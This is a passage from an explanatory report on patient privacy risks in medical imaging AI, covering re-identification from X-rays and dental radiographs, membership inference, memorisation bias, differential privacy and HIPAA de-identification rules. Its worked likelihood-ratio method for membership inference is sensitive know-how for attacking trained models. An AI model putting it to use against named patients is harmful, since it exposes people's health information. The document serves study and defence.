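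The same technology can also benefit patients. A hospital could use it to catch X-rays filed under the wrong name. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* cites a rate of 0.075 per cent for this error at one hospital. Developers can also use the technology to check that no patient appears in both their training and test images. Researchers therefore have good reasons to keep improving these models and to publish them.

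### Altering the picture itself

A hospital could slightly alter the anatomy shown in an image before releasing it, to make the patient harder to identify. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) trained a model to replace the features that distinguish one patient's chest X-ray from another's with a mixture of features from two other people, while keeping signs of disease. They measured privacy by how well a matcher could tell whether an altered X-ray and a different, unaltered one showed the same patient. The matcher's AUC, the measure introduced for mammogram tools, fell from 0.974 with the original images to 0.791. That is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the alteration made matching much harder but did not prevent it.

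The alteration also made the images slightly less useful. Models trained on the original X-rays detected disease with an average AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.786 for models trained on the altered ones. About half of this loss came from compressing and rebuilding the images. The loss was greater for emphysema, a lung disease that appears as a faint change in texture. Mammography could have the same problem, because early signs of cancer can be equally faint.

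An older method, which bends the shapes in an image, was better than LAPIS at hiding which original an altered image came from. A simple comparison found the original for 22 per cent of images altered by the older method and 35 per cent of those altered by LAPIS. But Paul and colleagues found that the older method was less effective at preventing matches with the patient's other X-rays. A hospital would have to decide which kind of match was more important to prevent.

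Developers of de-identification methods can easily overestimate how well they work. Tian and colleagues also built a tool to remove identifying features, which reduced their matcher's success on chest X-rays from 91 to 21 per cent. The competing matchers in that test were trained on unaltered images. An attacker who knew the method could train a matcher on altered images, as Paul and colleagues did for every method they tested.

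Matchers also appear to rely on more than anatomy. When Paul and colleagues compared only X-rays taken under similar conditions, the AUC for LAPIS fell further, to 0.742, so some of the earlier success came from recognising how the X-rays were taken. The main figures from other studies may include the same effect, since patients often return to the same hospital and machine.

### Mammograms remain untested

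No published study appears to have tested whether software can recognise a woman by matching two of her mammograms. None of Tian and colleagues' eleven collections contains mammograms. The results for chest X-rays make such matching plausible but do not show that it works for mammograms.

Mammograms may be harder to match because the breast has no bones to give it a fixed shape, the machine squeezes it slightly differently each time, and its tissue changes with age. But a screening programme takes the same standard views of each woman every few years, and scars, calcium deposits, implants and metal clips left after a biopsy may last from one examination to the next.

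A collection like OPTIMAM, which holds repeated examinations of the same women, could be used to test whether a model can recognise individual women. Researchers would need to compare each woman with others X-rayed on the same machine. Otherwise, a model that recognised only machines, as *DeepMammo* does, could appear to recognise women.

### Identifying people from dental radiographs

There is far more evidence for teeth, because forensic experts have long used them to identify the dead. Teeth survive decay and fire well, and fillings and crowns make each mouth more distinctive. Interpol recommends teeth as one of the main ways to identify disaster victims, according to *Applications of contemporary artificial intelligence technology in forensic odontology*. People who have had a lot of complicated dental work are easier to identify than those who have had little or none, so their radiographs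 are probably harder to anonymise.

Forensic experts identifying a body usually start with a possible name. In one case in *Human identification through forensic skeletal analysis*, the police thought they knew who the dead person was. Experts compared a panoramic radiograph from that person's dental records with new periapical radiographs of the remains. The fillings, missing teeth and surgical wire in the jaw all matched, and the number on a metal plate in the leg matched hospital records.

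Software can now identify a person from a dental radiograph without knowing their name. Heinrich, Güttler and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic human identification based on dental X-ray radiographs using computer vision*, searched 61,545 panoramic radiographs of 33,206 people at a German hospital. Their software marks distinctive points, such as the edge of a filling, and counts how many match points in another image. Two images of the same person had an average of 52 matching points, while images of different people had about 4. The team identified all 43 people they searched for, including three who had died. They succeeded with a child who had few dental treatments to compare and with a patient whose radiographs were taken nearly 11 years apart.

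The team tried eight combinations of settings, and only one achieved the perfect score, putting the right person first in all 43 cases. They also chose the settings using the same people they then identified. Only 80 per cent of the reference images gave a definite match, so some people were identifiable only because the hospital held several radiographs of them.

*A Review on Automatic Personal Identification Using Panoramic Radiographs and Computed Tomography* (Heinrich, 2026) collected 15 studies that matched panoramic radiographs with each other. *Personal identification via matching of curved multiplanar computed tomography reconstructions* (Woitke, Teichgräber and colleagues, 2025) converted CT scans of the jaw to look like panoramic radiographs. The table shows some of the results from Heinrich's review.

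| Method and year | People searched for | Radiographs searched | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points, 2018 | 40 | 43,467 | 85% |
| Matching points, 2020 | 43 | 61,545 | 100% |
| Matching points, 2024 | 70 | 105,251 | 100% |
| Matching points, starting with CT scans, 2025 | 50 | 82,036 | 72% |
| Neural network, 2022 | 1,663 | 1,663 | 66% |
| Neural network, 2023 | 503 | 503 | 93% |

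Matching points, the simpler technique, has done best in large collections and needs no training data. But the three corpses in Heinrich and colleagues' study were the only ones in all 15 studies, and real cases can be harder. In another study in the review, software correctly identified only five of ten dead people from CT scans of the sinuses. Heinrich warns that results from small, similar groups of patients may exaggerate how well the methods would work in practice.

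The easier task is more relevant to privacy, though, because an attacker would normally compare two ordinary radiographs of a living patient, taken in good conditions. Most of these studies tested that kind of comparison, but they did not test bitewings, which show only some of the teeth. Heinrich notes that a single distinctive tooth or filling can be enough for a match, so a bitewing could still identify someone, but researchers would need to measure how often.

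### Confirming a match and searching a population

The privacy risk from a matcher depends on how many people its user has to search through. Suppose a matcher links images of different people 0.1 per cent of the time and images of the same person 93 per cent of the time. If someone uses a named patient's X-ray to search a database with one image from each of a million people, including that patient, the matcher will return about 1,000 false matches (999,999 × 0.001) and probably the correct one. Any single match therefore has slightly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct.

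Suppose a journalist has a politician's X-ray and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular record in a leaked database belongs to the politician. If the same matcher reports a match, that probability rises to about 99.9 per cent. A matcher can therefore be very good at confirming a suspicion even if it is almost useless for searching a population.

The error rate in this example is lower than the 1.8 per cent that Packhäuser and colleagues reported. At 1.8 per cent, a search of a million people would return about 18,000 false matches. An attacker could set a stricter threshold or look only at the closest matches, but would then miss more of the true ones. The closest match was nearly always correct in Packhäuser and colleagues' search test, but that test covered about 26,000 images and always included the right patient. In a real search, the person may not be in the database,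 and the closest match will then be someone else.

Other details in the data can narrow the search for a patient. If an attacker knows a woman's age and region, and only 1,000 of the million people fit, the matcher will return about one false match instead of 1,000. Grouping ages and hiding locations therefore remain useful even when the image can identify someone, because they keep the number of candidates high.

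Dental radiographs may give less protection. Heinrich and colleagues also searched for ten people who had no radiograph in their database, which required about 615,000 comparisons. A false-match rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 615 false matches, but the team's most reliable threshold produced none. Ten people at one hospital are too few to establish the error rate for a whole country, and Heinrich warns in a review that large standard implants can make two people look alike. Still, the result suggests that it may already be feasible to search a large population for one person using dental radiographs.

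### Whether impractical re-identification should count

The OAIC's reasoning in the I-MED case depended on how practical it would be to identify someone. Under its guidance, information is generally not personal if identifying someone is "so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it occurring", given the cost, difficulty and time involved. This is sensible, because if a remote theoretical possibility of identification were enough, hospitals could hardly share any detailed medical data without treating it as personal.

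However, AI has greatly reduced one part of the effort, the computing, which nobody could now reasonably call excessively expensive or slow. In 2020, the most thorough dental searches took up to about five hours per person in a database of some 60,000 images. Tian and colleagues trained their model in two days on four gaming graphics cards, and they made the code and trained model public. The model processes 128 images in about 0.15 seconds. At that speed, one card could convert 30 million images into comparable lists of numbers in about ten hours, not counting the time to load the files. Comparing a named X-ray with all of them would then take seconds.

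The attacker still needs access to the de-identified collection and a named image of the person, neither of which AI supplies. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest that a named image might come from a stolen CD or a data breach at a hospital or insurer. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) gives more weight to the difficulty of obtaining identified images. It treats the ability to match two X-rays of the same person as unremarkable, and argues that the risk depends on how likely an intruder is to have a nearly complete register of comparable images from the population.

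That fairly describes an attempt to identify everyone in a collection, but a person who wants to find one patient needs only one named image. Someone who stole that image from a hospital probably has the patient's medical record too, so a match would often add little. But the record may cover only one clinic, while a large collection may include the patient's scans from other places and later years. I-MED also shared written reports, so a match could reveal a diagnosis as well as another picture.

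Patients with repeated X-rays are the most exposed to matching and may also be harmed most by it. In ChestX-ray14, 50 per cent of their images showed signs of disease, compared with 27 per cent of images from people with a single X-ray, according to Paul and colleagues. An average risk for the whole collection would hide this difference.

The OAIC's conclusion about I-MED still seems reasonable for the conditions it examined. Annalise.ai held the data in a secure environment, could not pass it on and had promised not to make patients identifiable. An outsider with a powerful matcher and a named X-ray would have had nothing to compare it with. The finding therefore depended at least as much on restricted access as on the six processing steps. The risk would be much higher if the same files were on a public website, and the contract would not bind anyone who stole them.

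The finding also will not hold indefinitely. I-MED began sharing data in 2020, before Packhäuser and colleagues had shown that chest X-rays could identify patients. Matchers will keep improving while organisations hold such data, so a judgement about cost needs repeating. The OAIC accepts that organisations must actively assess and manage the risk of re-identification. In September 2026, Canada's privacy regulators similarly warned in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026) that AI may combine de-identified data with other information in ways that identify people.

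The obstacle described by the MIDI Task Group could also shrink. Heinrich proposes that hospitals help identify the dead by sharing the distinctive points from their radiographs through a central system, while the images stay at the hospitals. The points cannot be turned back into a picture, and they identify nobody unless someone links them to a patient's code or hospital. But forensic identification requires that link, so the system would come close to being the population register that intruders now lack. Some companies may already hold suitable images for a smaller group of people. A dental AI company that receives named radiographs from insurers and coded ones from practices could match the two, although there is no evidence that any company has done so.

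## What a trained model retains about its patients

A developer can delete every mammogram it holds and keep the model trained on them, as a company does when its OPTIMAM licence ends. Each image slightly changed the model's parameters during training, and deleting the file does not reverse the change. De-identifying the images beforehand does not prevent this, because training uses the image and its label, not the patient's name.

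The surest way to remove one woman's influence on a model is to retrain it without her images. The developer would first have to find them, which is hard if nobody can link them to her, and then test the new version. Most of her influence is harmless, since her mammogram only helped the model learn what tumours or healthy tissue generally look like. The concern is memorisation, where the model's output for a record changes because that record was in its training data. An outsider may be able to detect the change, and it may affect the patient's later results.

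### Membership inference as a statistical test

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given person's data was in its training set. It works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they trained on. High confidence alone doesn't show that an image was in the training set, since some images are easy for any model. An attacker has to compare the model's confidence on the image with that of similar models trained with and without it.

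The most effective current method is a likelihood-ratio test. The attacker sends a mammogram to the target model, notes the probability *p* that it gives to the correct answer, and converts this to *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then uses other models, called reference models, to estimate two such curves, one for models that trained on the mammogram and one for models that did not. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "with" curve at *s* divided by the height of the "without" curve:

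Λ = *f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*)

For example, models trained without the mammogram might typically give the correct answer a probability of 0.70, and models trained with it 0.90. On the converted scale these are 0.85 and 2.20. If both groups vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target model gives a probability of 0.88, Λ is about 13. This result is therefore about 13 times as likely if the mammogram was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who started with even odds should now be 93 per cent sure that it was, while one who started at 1 per cent should be only 11 per cent sure.

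The same curves show how exposed a record is. Its AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. In the example, the AUC is 0.97.

### Low average risk, high individual risk

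Researchers used to report one success rate for a whole collection, and it was usually close to chance. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the risk for each patient instead. They used seven collections: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and emergency department records. For each collection, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They calculated an AUC for every record and gave each patient the AUC of their most exposed record.

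On average across all records, the attacks still did little better than guessing, and they failed for most patients. But in every collection they worked very well for a few patients, and almost perfectly for some. Such patients are easy to miss in an average. If an attack always succeeded for 1 patient in 1,000 and amounted to guessing for everyone else, the average score would be 0.5005, compared with 0.5 for guessing alone.

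Taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk a little, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, checked this on chest X-rays by assigning membership at random. The most exposed 1 per cent of patients then had scores of about 0.61 or more, so noise of this size cannot explain scores of 0.95 or more.

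Knolle and colleagues used 360,159 screening mammograms from 19,429 women in EMBED, a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained models to estimate breast density, not to find cancer, and then compared the most exposed 1 per cent of records with the whole collection.

| Kind of mammogram | How common among the most exposed 1%, compared with the whole collection |
|---|---|
| Finding suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |
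| Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
| Benign finding | 1.6 times |

These figures show which mammograms carry the most risk, but they do not measure how often an attack would succeed. The first row is striking because the models were given no information about which mammograms looked suspicious. Suspicious findings are rare in screening, and rare records were also more exposed in the other collections. Among emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared in the most exposed group more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31 per cent more often. Small groups were generally the most over-represented, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so other causes must contribute.

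Larger models were also more vulnerable to attack. With the skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest model to 1 in 10,000 and then 1 in 1,000 for larger ones. It rose to 1 in 10 when the researchers kept the same architecture but doubled the width and height of the images from 64 to 128 pixels. They had also shrunk the mammograms to 64 pixels, which is far too coarse to show the small calcium deposits that can signal cancer. Commercial tools use much finer images and might retain more about individual women. But attacks were generally less successful on the much larger of the two collections used to compare model sizes, and commercial developers may train on even more women.

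Knolle and colleagues think some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. They draw on theoretical work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, who argued that a model has to fit unusual cases closely to handle new ones well. But not all memorisation improves accuracy. In November 2026, Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on top of an existing chest X-ray model. On one collection, a simple classifier and a more complex one were about equally good at detecting disease, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.766. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.9 for 1.4 per cent of patients with the simple classifier and 59.6 per cent with the complex one. A developer that measured this risk could thus remove much of it, without making detection worse, by choosing the simple classifier.

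### What an attacker must already have

According to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the study, an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record, and computers running similar models.

The last of these is the easiest to get. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using one ready-made model for comparison, which requires no training or specialised hardware. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Some of that success may reflect differences between hospitals, because the patients in each training set came from different hospitals than the patients outside it.

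Access to a commercial tool is harder to get, although anyone who can log in to a hospital's network might have it. The test also needs a precise probability, so a tool that shows only a whole number from 1 to 10 probably reveals less.

The main limit on the harm is that an attacker needs the patient's record. As with image matching, someone who has it may already know more than the model would reveal. But Knolle and colleagues found that some patients in emergency department records were still exposed when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested another model of health records and found no clear difference between patients whose records were used in training and those whose records were not, even when given long extracts from their histories. Neither result shows what an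 attacker could do with part of a mammogram.

What the attacker learns depends on who else was in the training data. In an article for Imperial College London, Ruth Ntumba quotes the computer scientist Ben Glocker, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, as saying that a patient's presence in a dataset drawn from a broad population may reveal little, but presence in a dataset limited to one disease reveals that the patient has it. The example is a model, trained only on people with cancer, that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work.

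Breast screening collections lie between these extremes. If a model were trained on a collection like OPTIMAM, which over-represents women with cancer, someone who learned that a woman was in the collection could raise their estimate of her chance of having cancer from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Learning that a patient was in a dental collection might reveal little more than which chain of practices they had visited.

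In TUM's announcement, Moritz Knolle, the study's lead author, gives a hypothetical example of harm. A person recovers from cancer and lets researchers use their medical data. Years later, an insurer learns through a data broker that the person's record was used to train a tumour model, and charges them a higher premium without explaining why.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (March 2026) concludes that existing attacks do not seriously threaten privacy under realistic conditions. It argues that an inference must be unequivocal to do real harm, and that attackers seldom start with even odds that a person is in the training data. The June results weaken the first point, because the test is close to unequivocal for some patients. The fall from 93 to 11 per cent in the example supports the second. For an ordinary screening model, membership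 inference currently looks like a small risk for most women. It deserves more attention when a developer trains on a group whose members would not want their membership known.

### Memorisation bias

Memorisation can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. In September 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues found in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that when a model reads a new record from someone whose earlier records helped to train it, its prediction can shift towards that person's earlier state of health. They call this memorisation bias.

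In one illustration, a patient called Alice has three normal ECGs in the training data and returns with a heart attack. Her new ECG still resembles the old ones in many ways. A model trained on the old ones gives a heart attack a much lower probability than an otherwise identical model that wasn't, and might miss it.

The researchers tested this on four collections: two of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. The largest held about 10.5 million ECGs from 1.8 million people. They divided each returning patient's records into earlier ones, available for training, and later ones, kept for testing. As in the June study, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient's earlier records were used to train 100 models and withheld from the other 100. For each later record, they compared the predictions of these two groups of models. As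 a check, they also split the models into groups at random and found no significant differences.

With the real split, predictions changed significantly for some later records in all four collections. The changes were small on average but exceeded 70 percentage points for some records. They became rarer and smaller as more time passed since a patient's last training record, but in the largest collection the researchers still detected some after more than 25 years.

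The type of model made a large difference. Predictions changed significantly for 1,469 of 65,402 later emergency department records (2.2 per cent) with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, but for only 0.1 per cent with a neural network of almost the same accuracy.

To see whether such changes could affect diagnosis, the team set a threshold for each condition and counted correct and incorrect results. When patients returned with a condition absent from their training records, models trained on those records had significantly lower sensitivity than models that were not. When patients returned in the same state of health, the models trained on their records had higher sensitivity and specificity. A model that predicts no change will be right about most people but less accurate for those who have just become ill.

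The experiment does not show how many diagnoses doctors would miss. Knolle and colleagues compared only later records for which they had already detected memorisation, and they had divided the records to include more new conditions than usual. No doctor reviewed the predictions. They call the number of missed diagnoses "modest" and regard the results as evidence of the effect's existence and direction, not its frequency.

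### Returning to the same screening programme

Screening programmes seem especially likely to create the conditions for this bias, because the same people return every few years. Knolle and colleagues' main example is Germany, where the breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves. Nearly all screening mammograms are normal. If a woman's normal mammogram is in the training data and she later develops cancer, the bias would make the model more likely to call her new mammogram normal too and miss the cancer. In England, a woman who attends every invitation has about seven screens, so a model trained on her first could read up to six more.

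A change in the score matters only if it crosses a threshold. Under MASAI's reading rule, a drop from 10 to 9 would mean that one reader instead of two examines a woman's mammogram, while a larger drop lower on the scale would change nothing.

The bias could also make a tool look better than it is, because most returning women are still healthy and the model would be unusually accurate for them. Knolle and colleagues warn that a trial's conclusion could be wrong unless researchers analysed people with new conditions separately.

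De-identification makes it hard to stop a model from reading the new images of people who contributed to its training, because neither the clinic nor the developer may know who those people are. A clinic could keep a list of contributors, but the list would reveal membership, which de-identification is supposed to hide. Membership inference could flag people whose records the model has memorised, but it takes a great deal of computing and would miss some of them. Excluding contributors would also leave few women for the tool to help if the developer had trained on most of the population.

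The problem may be easier to solve when the collection is pseudonymised. A hospital that holds the key could in principle use its own software to check whether a returning woman's images were used in training and, if so, send her mammogram to two human readers, without telling the developer who she is. A programme could also buy a model trained in another country. The EU's AI Act calls for training data that reflects the place where a system will be used, but in the rough Norwegian comparison of screening tools, commercial models did about as well as one trained on Norwegian mammograms.

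Knolle and colleagues did not test for the bias in mammograms or dental radiographs, so it cannot yet be assumed to occur in either. The June study found that models memorise some mammograms, but it did not follow women to their next screen. Knolle and colleagues suspect that the effect lasts longer where a patient's records change little over time. If so, a model might be likely to miss new decay in patients with many old fillings. OPTIMAM's repeated examinations with known outcomes would allow researchers to test directly whether the bias causes models to miss breast cancer.

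### Copies and synthetic images

A diagnostic model returns a score or an outline, so an attacker can only infer what was in its training data. A generative model produces images and can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. This matters because synthetic images have been proposed as an alternative to sharing real ones. If a generated mammogram belongs to no actual woman, a developer could use it without raising privacy concerns.

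Privacy filters are software meant to catch copies by rejecting any generated image too similar to a real patient's. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested such filters on RoentGen, a model that makes chest X-rays from written descriptions. They generated about 100,000 images using descriptions from the model's own training data. The filter linked 8,656 images to the patient whose description had produced them, but still passed 775 of these as safe. The researchers inspected the images that had passed and found many that closely resembled the original X-rays.

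The filters also wrongly flagged between 77 and 84 per cent of real X-rays from people who were not in the training data. Ten filters that differed only in their random starting values all agreed on fewer than half of the images. A hospital that relied on one of these filters would discard most of its harmless images and still release some near-copies.

The study used one collection and prompts designed to provoke copying, so it does not show how often copies would appear in ordinary use or in mammograms. Synthetic images are also limited for testing cancer software, because a generated mammogram has no real patient who can be followed to see whether she develops cancer.

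### Recognising patients through foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. It turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which a hospital might share in place of the image. *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* (Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features could identify patients.

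| Type of image | Re-identified from the foundation model's features | Re-identified by a model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 46.3% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 25.9% | 63.7% |

The features therefore keep enough detail to recognise some people, so sharing them is not equivalent to sharing anonymised images. This risk differs from membership inference because it applies to images put into the model, whether or not they were in the training data.

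In March 2026 a group led by Rui Santos of the Spross Research Institute in Zurich responded in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their article is a commentary on existing research, although The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) presented it as a new study. The widely repeated figure of 94 per cent is, in Nebbia and colleagues' results, the re-identification rate for one type of retinal scan, using a model trained for re-identification. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* instead describes it as the accuracy of predicting traits such as age and sex.

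Santos and colleagues argue that predicting someone's age, sex or ethnicity does not identify them, and that linking an image to a name normally takes deliberate effort and a lot of other data. Askari and Golnari's results support a related distinction between predicting such traits and inferring membership, because membership inference worked as well as before when they erased most of the information about sex, race and age from their models' features. But Nebbia and colleagues measured re-identification as well as trait prediction, so the argument about traits does not answer their main finding. The argument about linking images to names does limit that finding, because an attacker still needs a named image to compare.

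### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn about any one patient during training, whereas filters and access rules are meant to stop leaks from a model that has already memorised its patients. At each step, the training program caps each record's influence on the parameters and then adds random noise to the update, leaving the images unchanged.

The guarantee compares two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's data. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

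P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the results can differ, and a smaller value gives more protection. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. In their September experiments, Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records.

If δ is small enough to ignore, the formula limits membership inference. No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it, so the likelihood ratio Λ cannot exceed e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person's data was used in training are multiplied by Λ after the attack. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can reach at most 2.718 to 1, a probability of about 73 per cent (2.718 / 3.718).

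| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are theoretical worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. At ε = 10 the formal guarantee is almost worthless, though the noise may still defeat currently known attacks.

The strength of the protection also depends on whether it applies to each record or to each patient. Developers usually protect each record because that is simpler. A standard screening examination produces four mammograms, and the limits add up, so protection at ε = 1 for each image guarantees only ε = 4 for the woman. In the June study, some patients exceeded the limit calculated for single records at ε = 1. In September, Knolle and colleagues found that protecting single records reduced memorisation bias but did not remove it,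 even at ε = 1. When they protected whole patients, no more than two later ECGs in either collection showed a significant change at any setting they tried, including ε = 1,000.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise added to hide individual patients can also hide what is medically unusual about them. A model may learn what a common tumour looks like from thousands of women, so capping each woman's influence does little harm. For a rare cancer, it may have only a handful of examples. Those examples matter most for training, but they come from the women who most need privacy protection.

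Estimates of how much privacy protection reduces overall accuracy conflict. TUM quotes Georgios Kaissis, a senior author of the June paper, who describes the changes as too small to affect the model's calculations, and that paper cites research in which strong protection caused little loss of accuracy. But in the September experiments, which Kaissis also co-authored, accuracy on new patients fell as protection increased. Those experiments probably overstate the loss caused by the method itself, because the researchers protected whole patients by keeping only one record for each, which discarded 69 per cent of the training records in one ECG collection. A better method would protect whole patients without discarding any of their records.

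For mammograms, the June study trained differentially private models on EMBED and found that stronger protection made attacks less successful. These models estimated breast density, which depends on the whole breast. A cancer may show up only as a few faint specks, so the noise added for privacy could do more damage to a model that detects cancer. No result described here shows how many cancers a private screening model would miss, which a programme would need to know to weigh the protection against the harm.

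Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). Federated learning keeps images at each hospital during training, but it is no substitute for differential privacy because membership inference works on the finished model.

### AI agents as privacy auditors

A hospital that buys a model cannot tell from the model's accuracy how much patient data the model has memorised. Knolle and colleagues recommend auditing the risk to each patient before anyone uses the model. The audit requires training many similar models, and the team's experiments took about 900 hours on one powerful graphics processor. It also requires software that few hospital teams have the time or expertise to write.

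AI agents can already do part of this work. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three general-purpose AI models a clinical prediction model, its patient data and a written specification for four security tests, including membership inference. The agents had to write and run the code without help, then report a combined score. Each made 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in 11. The data were tables of breast tumour measurements and intensive care records, not images.

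An audit costs less than a dollar, so cost would no longer be a reason to skip this kind of test. But the agents followed detailed instructions, and the test they were given measured the attack's accuracy over the whole data set. A model could pass that test and still expose a few patients almost completely, which is the problem the June study found with averages. An agent that can run the test for a hospital could also run it for an attacker who has a patient's record and access to the model.

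## What the law allows without the patient's permission

Clinics in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia can lawfully give developers large sets of past mammograms or dental radiographs to train a product without asking the patients, but the conditions differ. Most cases depend on whether the data relates to identifiable people, who decides how to use it, what legal ground permits the use, what the clinic must tell patients, and whether patients can object. The first question matters most because privacy law largely stops applying if nobody is identifiable in the legal sense, so the other four rarely arise.

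### De-identification under US law

The main American law on patient privacy is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its Privacy Rule protects health information that could identify a patient. The rule applies to health insurers and to clinics that carry out certain transactions electronically, such as insurance claims. A dentist who never carries out such transactions electronically may not be covered. The rule also applies to business associates, the companies that handle patient information for a clinic or insurer. These normally include a developer whose software analyzes a clinic's images.

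The Safe Harbor method is one of two ways a clinic can take images outside the Privacy Rule, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. The clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Removing the dates makes mammograms less useful to developers. A developer who received only years might know that a woman had a clear mammogram in 2022 and a cancer diagnosis in 2024, but not whether they were about 12 or 36 months apart.

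The Expert Determination method lets the clinic keep more detail if a person with suitable statistical expertise concludes, and documents, that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs* (2020) describes this process for a collection of bone X-rays. The developers removed the DICOM metadata and blacked out identifying text, but kept each patient's age, sex and institution. They used US census data to test whether those three details could identify anyone. They did not test whether the X-rays themselves could be matched with other images of the same person, which an expert today would have good reason to consider.

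Once the images meet either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use, although HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains. The clinic can give or sell all 100,000 to a developer for any purpose, and HIPAA does not require it to tell the patients or let them object. The standard was still in force in July 2026, according to *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

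In May 2026 a member of a medical physicists' mailing list said they had heard that "big data companies" were looking to buy de-identified images from hospitals and imaging centres. Another member understood that a provider could sell them without consent. In a reply on the same list, *De-identification, was Re*, Clunie (2026) cautioned that removing enough detail while keeping the images useful for research "may be non-trivial".

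### Business associates and the ban on sales

A developer that already reads a clinic's images can't simply keep identifiable copies for its own purposes. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), limits a business associate such as this developer to the uses in its contract. The developer also may not do anything with the information that the clinic could not, with narrow exceptions such as managing its own business.

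However, the clinic may let the developer de-identify the images, even if the clinic has no use for the result, as long as the contract authorises it, which HHS requires. A short clause in VideaHealth's agreement allows the company to de-identify patient information, so it can move radiographs outside HIPAA with the practice's permission but without the patient's.

HIPAA also allows data that remains identifiable to be used for research in two ways. A clinic can share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. A review board can also waive the need for patients' authorisation, for example because asking them would be impracticable.

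| Route | Who must approve | Details that can remain | What the clinic may charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Nobody outside the clinic | Year, state and most ages | Any price |
| Expert Determination | A qualified expert | Those the expert judges safe | Any price |
| Limited data set | Nobody outside, but the recipient signs an agreement | Full dates, town and postcode | The cost of preparing and sending the data |
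| Research waiver | A review board | Those the research needs | The cost of preparing and sending the data |

Product development does not automatically qualify for the research routes. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", according to *FAIR human neuroscientific data sharing to advance AI driven research and applications* (2023). A developer that plans to publish its findings has a stronger claim to these routes than one that only wants to improve its next release.

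The limits on price come from a ban on selling identifiable health information without the patient's authorisation. A sale includes any disclosure for which the recipient pays the clinic, directly or indirectly. One exception covers the sale or merger of the clinic, so a dental chain that buys a practice can acquire its radiographs without asking each patient.

Patients have little control over the research routes either. The clinic must follow its published privacy notice, but the notice does not have to describe each project. A patient can ask the clinic to restrict how it uses her information. The clinic can usually refuse, but if it agrees, it must honor the restriction.

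### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Matt Dinerstein, who stayed at the University of Chicago Medical Center twice in June 2015, tested these rules in court. The university had given Google patient records from 2010 to mid-2016 to train software to predict patients' medical needs. The records left out names but included dates of care. The agreement barred Google from identifying anyone and gave the university a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its non-commercial research.

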